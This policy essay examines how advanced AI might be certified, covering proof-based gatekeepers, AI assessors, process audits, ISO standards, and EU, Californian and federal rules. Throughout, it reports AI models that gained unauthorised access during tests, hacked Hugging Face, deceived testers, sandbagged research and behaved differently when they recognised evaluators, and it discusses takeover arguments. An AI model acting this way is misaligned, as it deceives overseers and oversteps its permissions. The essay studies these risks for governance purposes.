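The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI's output through once that output has been verified.

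The programme's emphasis has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to fund a team to build specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann wants the programme to concentrate on making society more resilient.

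ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems because, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that risky, powerful AI might not become openly available. The programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

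ARIA changed course because AI was advancing too quickly, and because a gatekeeper achieves little if people can get the same AI without one. The change does not show that the mathematics failed. The original plan would have produced guarantees about what a powerful AI does, whereas most of the new work would produce guarantees about what the AI makes, such as a firewall. These later guarantees are much more achievable. A hospital can use a proven firewall without trusting the AI that wrote it, but it still has no certificate for the AI that drafts its prescriptions.

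Good evidence shows that proof works for software. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed to write such proofs has so far grown very quickly with the size of the system, but ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

### Relying on proofs that people did not write

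The best reason to take that bet seriously comes from mathematics. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking and accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. The result does not depend on whether the author was a professor or an AI, or whether the author was honest.

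Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a form a computer can check. Human mathematicians had found that proof in the 1990s, after more than three centuries of attempts. But a checker would work the same way on a proof of a theorem that no human had managed to prove. People can therefore rely on a result they could not have found themselves, as long as they understand what it states and trust the checker.

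The same division of labour can work for machines. Suppose an AI searches for a formula that gives every possible state of the pump and patient a danger score. The checker must confirm that the score starts at 10 or below, that nothing in the world model can raise it while the controller is running, and that every dangerous state scores above 10. If so, the modelled patient can never reach a dangerous state. Finding the formula may take an enormous search, but checking it can take far less computation. Ammann describes a family of such "certificates", some of them neural networks, and wants AI to do the searching while the checker stays small and trusted. Dalrymple observes that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than ordinary tests, because the AI must prove its program correct for all cases, not just the tested ones.

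People still have to get the specification right. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It fits on one line, mathematicians agree on every term, and it does not depend on any fact about the world. Even so, omitting the single word "positive" would make it false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

"Does no serious harm" is far harder to specify. A drug that saves a patient's life may damage the kidneys, and whether that counts as serious harm depends on what would have happened without the drug. Somebody also has to decide whose harm counts, over how many years, and how much risk is acceptable. A careless specification can be satisfied in useless ways. For example, an insulin pump that never delivers insulin would meet a requirement never to cause low blood sugar through an overdose, but the patient would die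 without the insulin.

Ammann suggests limiting how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. This handles the kidney case better, but it requires a world model good enough to predict what would happen if the system did nothing. It also leaves open how much risk to accept, which is not a mathematical question. The programme therefore includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks. It is also developing tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification, because as machines do more of the checking, more depends on the parts that people wrote.

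A proof would not make certifiers redundant either. As Ammann points out, a regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system it is assessing. Someone has to confirm that the pump on sale runs the software in the proof and that its sensors work as the world model assumes. These are ordinary jobs for an assessor, and easier than judging the whole controller from its behaviour.

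### AI systems as assessors

When a claim can't be stated formally, an assessor has to read, test and judge, and there is too much for a person to read. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity after finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for similar cases flagged 9.2 million records, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to spend one minute on each. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

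Skilled people are also scarce. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. AI assessors could supply some of that expertise and finish assessing each new version of a model before its developer replaces it.

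The problem is that someone then has to certify the assessor, which is the regress Yampolskiy described. People tolerate this regress when they certify lifts, where the human inspector is very different from the thing inspected, but an AI assessor may be closely related to the model it assesses. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had its predecessor, Opus 4.5, score the new model's training tasks on whether they might encourage power-seeking. No task scored above 18 out of 100. The August risk report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

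It matters whether AI assessors are related, because a second opinion is valuable only if it is independent. If two assessors each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If they learned the same blind spots from the same training data, they still miss 10%. The obvious remedy is to use assessors from different developers, though these may have learned from much of the same text.

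One way to stop the regress is to end it at a checker too simple to need certifying, as with Lean. The assessor supplies a proof for the checker to verify, so nobody needs to trust the assessor. A weaker version works without a formal proof. If an AI assessor claims to have found a fault, a person can ask to see it and can often confirm it within minutes, for example by checking that the model prescribed ten times the right dose. But a certificate depends on the assessor's report that it found no faults, and a person can't check that report in the same way because there is nothing to show.

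Researchers can test an assessor on models with faults they have planted themselves, to judge how much to trust it when it finds nothing. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes several such exercises. In one, its automated auditor found the concerning behaviour in 7 of 10 cases without human help. In another, a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and did not flag either of the two harmless ones.

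This is the most practical answer to the regress because it treats the assessor like a medical test, which doctors can use once they know its error rate. But the sample is still small, and seven detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The three saboteurs had no training in hiding their sabotage, and most of the exercises used weaker models than the ones Anthropic now needs to assess. One of the three misses was also worrying because the model was quietly holding back on research, which is easy to mistake for being bad at it.

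A model may also behave differently depending on who is examining it. Krywko reports that in an August 2026 study, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with users who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. If models can also recognise an AI assessor, the assessor's error rate on planted faults may not carry over to real assessments.

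People can also catch what an AI assessor misses, if they have a reason to look. Anthropic first searched for the cybersecurity incidents by having an AI agent go through about 141,000 records, and the agent overlooked a set in which models had internet access. The company discovered the gap while assembling files that METR, an outside assessor, had requested, and found the fourth incident in the overlooked records.

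The most ambitious proposal is debate, in which one AI defends an answer and another attacks it, so that a person only has to judge their dispute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explores how debate could support a safety case. For the prescription model, one AI might argue that a run of unusual choices was medically sound, while its opponent pointed to the patient records that were the strongest evidence against this. The person would then look at a few records instead of thousands. This ends the regress with a human judge, but it works only if the truth is easier to defend than a clever falsehood. Researchers therefore test this in experiments where weaker judges oversee stronger models.

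## The view that the development process should be certified instead

An assessor may still find out how a developer made a model, even if they cannot tell what the finished model will do. Cihon and colleagues drew this conclusion from their doubts about very capable AI. Certification could govern the development of such a system while people are still in charge, even if nobody can act on a certificate for the finished system.

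Their paper gives two more reasons to look at the process, and both apply to modest systems too. First, careful development leaves few traces in the product, so somebody has to observe it from the inside. Second, criteria about people and institutions go out of date more slowly than technical ones. A rule that engineers must report bad test results to someone who can stop the release will still make sense for a much more capable model, but a required score on a particular test probably won't. For the technical criteria, the paper suggests an expert body that meets regularly to revise them, or a sunset clause that ends the programme unless somebody updates the criteria.

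Process certification also requires less of the assessor, who has to conclude only that the developer ran the tests it promised, told the right people the results and held back when it had said it would. Certifying the hospital model itself would require the assessor to conclude that the model is safe enough for its stated use.

Certifying the process gives weaker assurance than certifying the system, because a developer can follow a careful process and still produce a dangerous model. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra might have earned a process certificate, since OpenAI found the deception in testing and withheld the model, although the model would have failed any sensible test for a system certificate.

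### The gap in the 2021 review

Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven certification programmes and proposals, using public documents and three interviews. Four dealt with AI systems:

- The European Commission's white paper on AI proposed mandatory outside assessment for high-risk uses and, as the authors read it, voluntary self-certification for the rest.
- The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was developing a quality mark.
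- Malta's government had launched a voluntary scheme that certified a system for one particular use.
- Australia's chief scientist had proposed a "Turing Certification" for low-risk systems and the companies that make them.

Danish business and consumer groups were developing a label for organisations that handle data responsibly. The other two programmes certified people. One was a two-day executive course at Queen's University in Canada, and the other was Elements of AI, a Finnish civics course with more than 500,000 sign-ups.

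These were sorted into four categories, and each was rated for feasibility, for how reliably a certificate would match the facts (symbol-substance coupling), and for how well the criteria would serve their purpose (means-ends coupling).

| What the programme certifies | Feasibility | Certificate matches the facts | Criteria serve the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, by their own developers | High | Low | Medium |
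| AI systems, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |
| Individuals, by a third party | Medium | Low | Low |
| Organisations, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |

The paper's ratings are judgments, and one of them is inconsistent. The table gives third-party certification of systems a "high" rating for matching the facts, but the text gives it "medium" because assessment and enforcement can both fall short in practice. Medium seems safer, since several of the programmes had not started and nobody had yet applied to the Maltese one, which left little experience to justify a high rating.

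All seven programmes certified a system or an organisation rather than the development process, though some examined the process too. Malta asked applicants to describe how they developed and maintained their systems, and the Australian proposal would have audited a company's development methods together with the company and its product. The authors thought that not certifying the process made the programmes worse at detecting careless development and at encouraging good habits inside companies.

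The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, since an assessor can hardly certify an organisation without looking at how it works. It matters most when something changes. If the hospital supplier trains next year's model by a new method, a certificate for this year's model doesn't cover it, whereas under a process certificate the supplier would have to show that the new method still meets the criteria.

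### One training run, stage by stage

The paper did not specify what a process certificate for advanced AI would contain. The criteria in the table below are illustrative, and no existing scheme uses them. The example is a frontier developer that is about to train a general-purpose model and will later use it to make a product for hospitals.

| Stage | Possible criterion | Evidence the assessor needs | Who could supply it |
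|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | A named executive approves the run after reading a forecast of the model's abilities and a list of conditions for stopping | The forecast, the signed approval, the computing budget | The executive's office; the company that rents out the computers |
| Data | The dataset excludes what the developer has promised to exclude, such as identifiable patient records | A list of sources, the filtering code, random samples of the dataset | The data team, with the assessor drawing the samples |
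| Training | Engineers pause the run when an agreed warning sign appears | Training logs, saved copies of the model, a record of changes to the rewards | The training team; logging software that the team cannot edit |
| Testing | The developer sets the tests and pass marks beforehand and reports every result | A dated test plan and all results, including those of abandoned tests | The test team; outsiders who repeat some of the tests |
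| Internal use | The model gets access to company computers only after passing its tests, and under monitoring | Records of permissions, alerts and responses to alerts | The security team; staff who work with the model |
| Security of the weights | No single employee can copy the weights out of the company | Access logs and reports of practice break-ins | The security team; the outside specialists who tried to break in |
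| Release | Someone with no stake in sales can block the release | The release decision, any written objections, the terms of staff bonuses | The head of safety; the board |
| Incident reporting | The developer reports serious incidents by a deadline and searches for similar ones | The incident log, checked against complaints from outside | The incident team; hospitals and other customers |

Most of this evidence comes from the developer, which is the obvious weakness. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Evidence that the developer did not create is especially valuable. Suppose the computing bill shows ten million hours of chip use in a quarter, but the developer's declared training runs account for only eight million. The assessor can ask about the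 other two million without understanding the models.

The rule about reporting every test result is meant to keep developers from repeating a test until the model passes and then reporting only the pass. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in five chance of passing a certain test by luck. A developer that quietly runs the test up to five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to show the assessor. If the developer reports every result, the assessor also sees any failures that came before the pass.

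Process certification and system certification overlap in testing, because the tests are run on the model itself. Evaluation awareness can distort the results of these tests, as it can with any others. But a process certifier vouches that the developer ran the agreed tests and respected the results, and can do so truthfully even while doubting that the tests were good enough. Hospitals would need to understand that the certificate covers only this.

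Internal use needs to be assessed separately because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole company rather than judging any component in isolation, since risk comes from software, hardware and management working together. A model that behaves well in a sealed test environment may be dangerous in a company that grants permissions carelessly.

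An annual visit would miss much of this. The same paper proposes periodic in-depth assessments for things that change slowly (such as safety culture), extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring for the rest.

### What an ISO certificate attests

In 2021, Cihon and colleagues hoped that early work at ISO might produce a process-focused certificate for AI. That work produced the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, which came out in December 2023. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates. The standard, whose approach ISO calls "process-oriented", requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

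ISO writes the standard, private firms issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the firms. According to IBM, the American accreditation body ANAB recognised its first certifier for the standard, Schellman, in 2024. Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate from Schellman in January 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules specifically for these certifiers, followed in July 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as an addition to an existing general standard for certification bodies, meant to ensure that auditors have specialised knowledge of AI. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* now lists it among ANAB's requirements. In Britain, UKAS gave its first accreditation for the standard to BSI, the national standards body. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, along with a Dutch accreditation, although CEPA dates the British one to January 2026.

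Outsiders can now rely on a complete chain of checks, but the resulting certificate covers only how a company manages AI risks, not how ChatGPT or Claude behaves. This kind of management standard also lets the company decide how much risk to accept. Two developers could therefore both hold the certificate even if one stops training at the first sign of deception and the other continues.

Companies can blur this distinction. IBM got its certificate in under three months, with no failures to meet the standard, and says this validates that its Granite models align with recognised best practices for safe and responsible AI. A hospital could easily take that as a finding about the models. The clean result may reflect good management, as IBM believes, or an undemanding standard, and the hospital cannot tell which from the certificate alone.

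ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so it can cover systems that a company uses only internally. But each certificate covers only a stated scope, and CEPA notes that large technology companies have certified only parts of their AI operations. Before relying on a certificate, a hospital or a rival developer should check whether it covers the research computers where the newest models run.

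### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets process rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some medical uses. In July 2026, according to CEPA, the European standards bodies published the first standard designed to help companies comply with the Act. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for these systems until 2027 and 2028.

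This is close to what the 2021 paper proposed, but it applies to particular uses of AI. Frontier models fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how their developers can comply, including by writing a framework for managing severe risks. Companies that sign the code promise to follow it, and the EU's AI Office supervises compliance, but no independent certifier attests that they keep the promise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that developers make their disclosures under California's law directly to regulators, so hospitals and competitors may never read them.

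The Act's reach inside companies is uncertain. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own research could argue that the exemption applies, although the argument would be weaker if the model also helped run a service for European customers.

### What California's laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers internal use more fully. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights, review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves, and manage the risk that a model in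 internal use evades oversight. The law has no specific requirements about training data or the decision to start a training run, so it covers the later stages in the table better than the first ones.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but it neither requires them to hire any nor creates a certificate. In ISO/IEC's terms, the result is a declaration by the supplier. It has some legal force because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. An amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The lower figure is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top category.

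The same amendments removed risk assessments for internal models from public view. Developers now send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the office keeps them confidential. The state therefore learns something about a developer's most advanced unreleased systems, but rivals can't be reassured by summaries they don't see.

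The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or hurt as a result. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify only if the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

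SB 813 concerns the auditors who assess AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency then has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to recognise "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

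The bill's first draft would have had private bodies certify AI models and applications, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire a verifier. It also requires the agency to announce that it does not endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive.

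SB 813 provides for something like accreditation of auditors, and anything a recognised auditor says about a developer is the auditor's own finding. The law defines these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 is a state law that covers internal use, so an auditor could examine how a developer controls its unreleased models if the developer invited it to. Much depends on the agency's criteria, because the law directs the agency to consider how auditors assess a system or model "in operation", which may or may not include one still in training.

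The law lets developers pay their verifiers at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from buying a pass, but a strict verifier could still lose the client the following year. Jahn and colleagues found the same pressure among food certifiers. Assessors of AI may depend on developers in other ways too. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

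A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing these audits after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still being developed. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

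An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. Such audits are voluntary in California. The Illinois law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Of these schemes, it comes closest to compulsory process certification for frontier AI, though an audit need not lead to a certificate.

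### When AI does the developing

The case for certifying development assumes that people control it, which is becoming less true. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. People could lose control of the development process well before they lose control of any finished system.

Suppose an engineer has to approve 200 AI-written changes to the training software in a day, and each takes ten minutes to understand. Understanding them all would take more than 33 hours, so the engineer will approve most of them after a glance or let another AI system review them. The records will still show that a person approved every change, so an assessor who checks only for signatures will find nothing wrong.

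The same difficulty affects nearly every row of the table. AI systems may have written the capability forecast that the executive reads, the filter for patient records, the tests, the monitoring software and the summary of the logs that goes to the assessor. If those systems are unreliable, or are working against their developer, the process is no more trustworthy than they are. The certifier then has to decide whether to trust some very capable AI systems, a judgment that process certification was supposed to make unnecessary.

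I would not conclude from this that the proposal has already failed.

People can pause a training run without understanding its code, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, so they may still be able to stop the work after they can no longer follow it. But somebody has to notice a reason to stop, and that gets harder as people understand less of what they approve.

One remedy is to measure how far automation has gone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that include how researchers spend their time, the share of the research budget spent on capital, such as computers, instead of staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. They want companies and outside bodies to start tracking these, with government support. They also suggest recording, for each past defect, how long it took to find, how serious it was, and how much human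 and automated review it had received. If serious defects take longer to find over time, oversight is probably falling behind.

Their most direct test is "oversight red-teaming". The company instructs an AI system to subvert the research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, and checks whether the company's normal safeguards detect it. An assessor could ask for the results, or choose what sabotage the AI attempts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that this mainly tests automated safeguards, when it also matters whether the people involved understand what is going on.

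An assessor could test that understanding by picking approved changes at random and asking the engineers who approved them to explain what the changes do. If the engineers can explain all of 60 changes, the assessor can be about 95% confident that they could explain at least 95% of the total. This would quickly expose rubber-stamping, but it would be almost useless against rare sabotage, because a sample of 60 has only a 0.6% chance of including a single malicious change among 10,000. Certifiers would also need a test designed to find sabotage.

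The harder problem is deciding what result should make a developer lose its certificate. *Comprehension Audits* notes that Chan and colleagues set no clear point at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic has reported figures on the role of AI in its development work and on its ability to oversee and intervene in what its agents do, but it has not proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. Without such levels, a developer could keep its certificate while honestly reporting every quarter that its staff understood less and less.

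*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. SB 53 provides a starting point because it already requires developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around its overseers. A certifier could go further and require, for example, that engineers be able to explain nine in ten of the changes they approve. That would slow research, and a developer that accepted the limit voluntarily could fall behind rivals that did not.

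## The view that licences or a halt are needed rather than certificates

A limit on automated research that binds every developer would require a law, and some critics think lawmakers willing to pass one should not settle for certificates. These critics agree with Cihon and colleagues that nobody could usefully certify a finished superhuman system. They also reject certifying its development instead, because nobody knows what development process would make such a system safe.

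### Why a careful process may prove little

The complaint describes means-ends decoupling, in which people follow the rules but the rules don't achieve their purpose. A hospital can set rules for sterilising instruments because doctors know that heat kills bacteria, and they can count infections afterwards to check that the rules work. For superintelligence, no established theory connects a training method to the resulting system's goals, and nobody has a record of building such systems safely. A developer could honestly choose its tests beforehand, report every result and give its head of safety a veto, and still be following a method that ends in disaster.

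Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue once it has more options than it had in training. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but doesn't supply that energy.

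They also explain that trial and error might not fix the process, because developers can safely study only systems too weak to overpower them, but the method has to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If it fails then, nobody may be left to revise the criteria.

How much this argument weakens process certification depends on the criterion. Protecting the weights from theft and reporting incidents promptly are useful whatever turns out to make an AI safe. The argument is much stronger against any criterion that treats passing a set of tests as permission to continue. It also assumes a sharp break between the systems people can study and the one that matters. If capabilities grow in small steps, each model is some guide to the next. Anthropic gave its earlier models' good record less weight after the jump to Mythos Preview, so earlier models are already a less reliable guide than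 they were, but this is far from showing that they are useless as one.

Critics also argue that certificates may lend legitimacy to a race between AI developers, because investors and lawmakers could take them as a sign that the danger is under control. IBM's use of a management certificate to vouch for its models shows how easily a modest finding can be overstated. There is little evidence on whether certificates have made any developer move faster.

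### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone should stop trying to build superintelligence. They want an international treaty requiring all computing power that could train or run more advanced AI to be kept in places that several countries monitor. As a cautious threshold, they suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods, since these let people do more with fewer chips.

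The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is narrower. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it.

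Under the Statement, a company could keep improving a model for hospitals as long as it was not on the way to superintelligence. Somebody would have to decide whether it was, which is hard to do with general-purpose models. A limit on chips avoids this judgment, because an inspector can count chips without understanding any AI. The price is that it also catches a good deal of harmless work. (Finding chips that a government has hidden is a separate problem.)

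### Licences that the state can refuse

Licensing lets development continue but has the state decide on each model. Pressure for binding rules grew after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for government safety standards and independent audits, both mandatory. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. The Future of Life Institute also signed, so at least some supporters of a halt will also work for weaker measures.

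*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
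| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer needs before release | To meet safety standards set by the government | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard to meet |

Only MONITOR is a full licensing scheme. This matters most when evaluators cannot tell whether a model is safe. Under MONITOR, the developer cannot release such a model, because nobody has approved it. If officials only have the power to block a release, the developer can go ahead unless they can justify stopping it.

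FRONTIER's first version, from July 2026, shows how demanding that justification can be. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination. A longer order required a written finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it expired after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary had to prove the case. These rules are sensible protections against an arbitrary official, but they also mean that a model able to hide its abilities could avoid an order altogether.

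The July version did license auditors. The largest developers would each have had to retain a licensed auditor who could see unredacted records at any time, and an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. This amounts to legally required accreditation, which goes further than California's voluntary scheme.

The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of the development process than the other proposals. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Chan and colleagues proposed ways to measure such automation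 but didn't decide how much is too much, which the bill would leave to CAISI.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would carry civil penalties and leave states free to pass stronger laws. The bill's weakness is that, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately, most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, those measures would take effect in autumn 2028, several generations of models later.

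### The review under Executive Order 14409

The federal government already reviews some models before release. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies on 2 June to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing these models to other trusted partners.

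The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves new medicines. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications.

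Events soon supported that reading. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank infers, reasonably, that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

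The GPT-5.6 episode is an encouraging sign that someone can act on a finding, because the state asked a leading developer to hold back a model and the developer did so for 12 days. But outsiders cannot tell what the government found, or what would have made it refuse to allow the release. The order sets out how to decide which models qualify for review but contains no test that a model must pass. The administration finished the detailed framework in August and reportedly declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a model, but objects to one president doing so under secret rules that leave room to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. A public certificate with published criteria would make such favouritism easier to spot.

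### Licences need tests too

Defenders of certification reply that a licensing official would be no better informed than a certifier. Both need criteria and assessors who can apply them to a model that may detect that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, arguing that its severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and other requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist.

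Under the benchmark in the July version of FRONTIER, a developer's precautions had to be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. To use invented figures, if a model's expected benefits were worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the model would pass if the chance of catastrophe was below 5%. An assessor who could not tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk could not say whether it passed. And if the catastrophe were human extinction, people would be unlikely to agree on any figure for its cost.

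A government assessor has no client to lose, so it escapes the pressure that Jahn and colleagues found among food certifiers. But nobody may be in a position to notice its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision with the agencies.

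A licence has the same measurement problem as a certificate and does not produce better knowledge. But it changes what happens when regulators don't know enough about a model, because a developer without a licence must stop. This is a large advantage when the tests are poor, provided officials are willing to refuse licences. An official under pressure from the industry and the White House may approve a model that nobody understands, and the licence is then worth no more than a bad certificate.

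Licences and certificates can also work together. Under MONITOR, independent organisations would assess models and the government would decide whether they could be released, so the assessor's finding would serve much the same purpose as a certificate.

### When a halt could end

A halt based on counting chips needs very little measurement to begin, but lifting it would require a great deal if it is meant to last until superintelligence can be built safely. The Statement makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting the halt, but does not specify what evidence should persuade the scientists or who would check that a particular developer was using the method they had agreed on.

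Certification could do the second job well. If researchers eventually agreed that a certain kind of proof, together with certain limits on what a system could reach, made it safe enough, an assessor could confirm that a developer had met those conditions before the halt was lifted for its project. Certification would help much less with the first job, because somebody else has to discover the right criteria before certifiers can apply them. Certified work on weaker systems might supply some of the evidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares would object that nobody can learn from such systems what happens with a stronger one.

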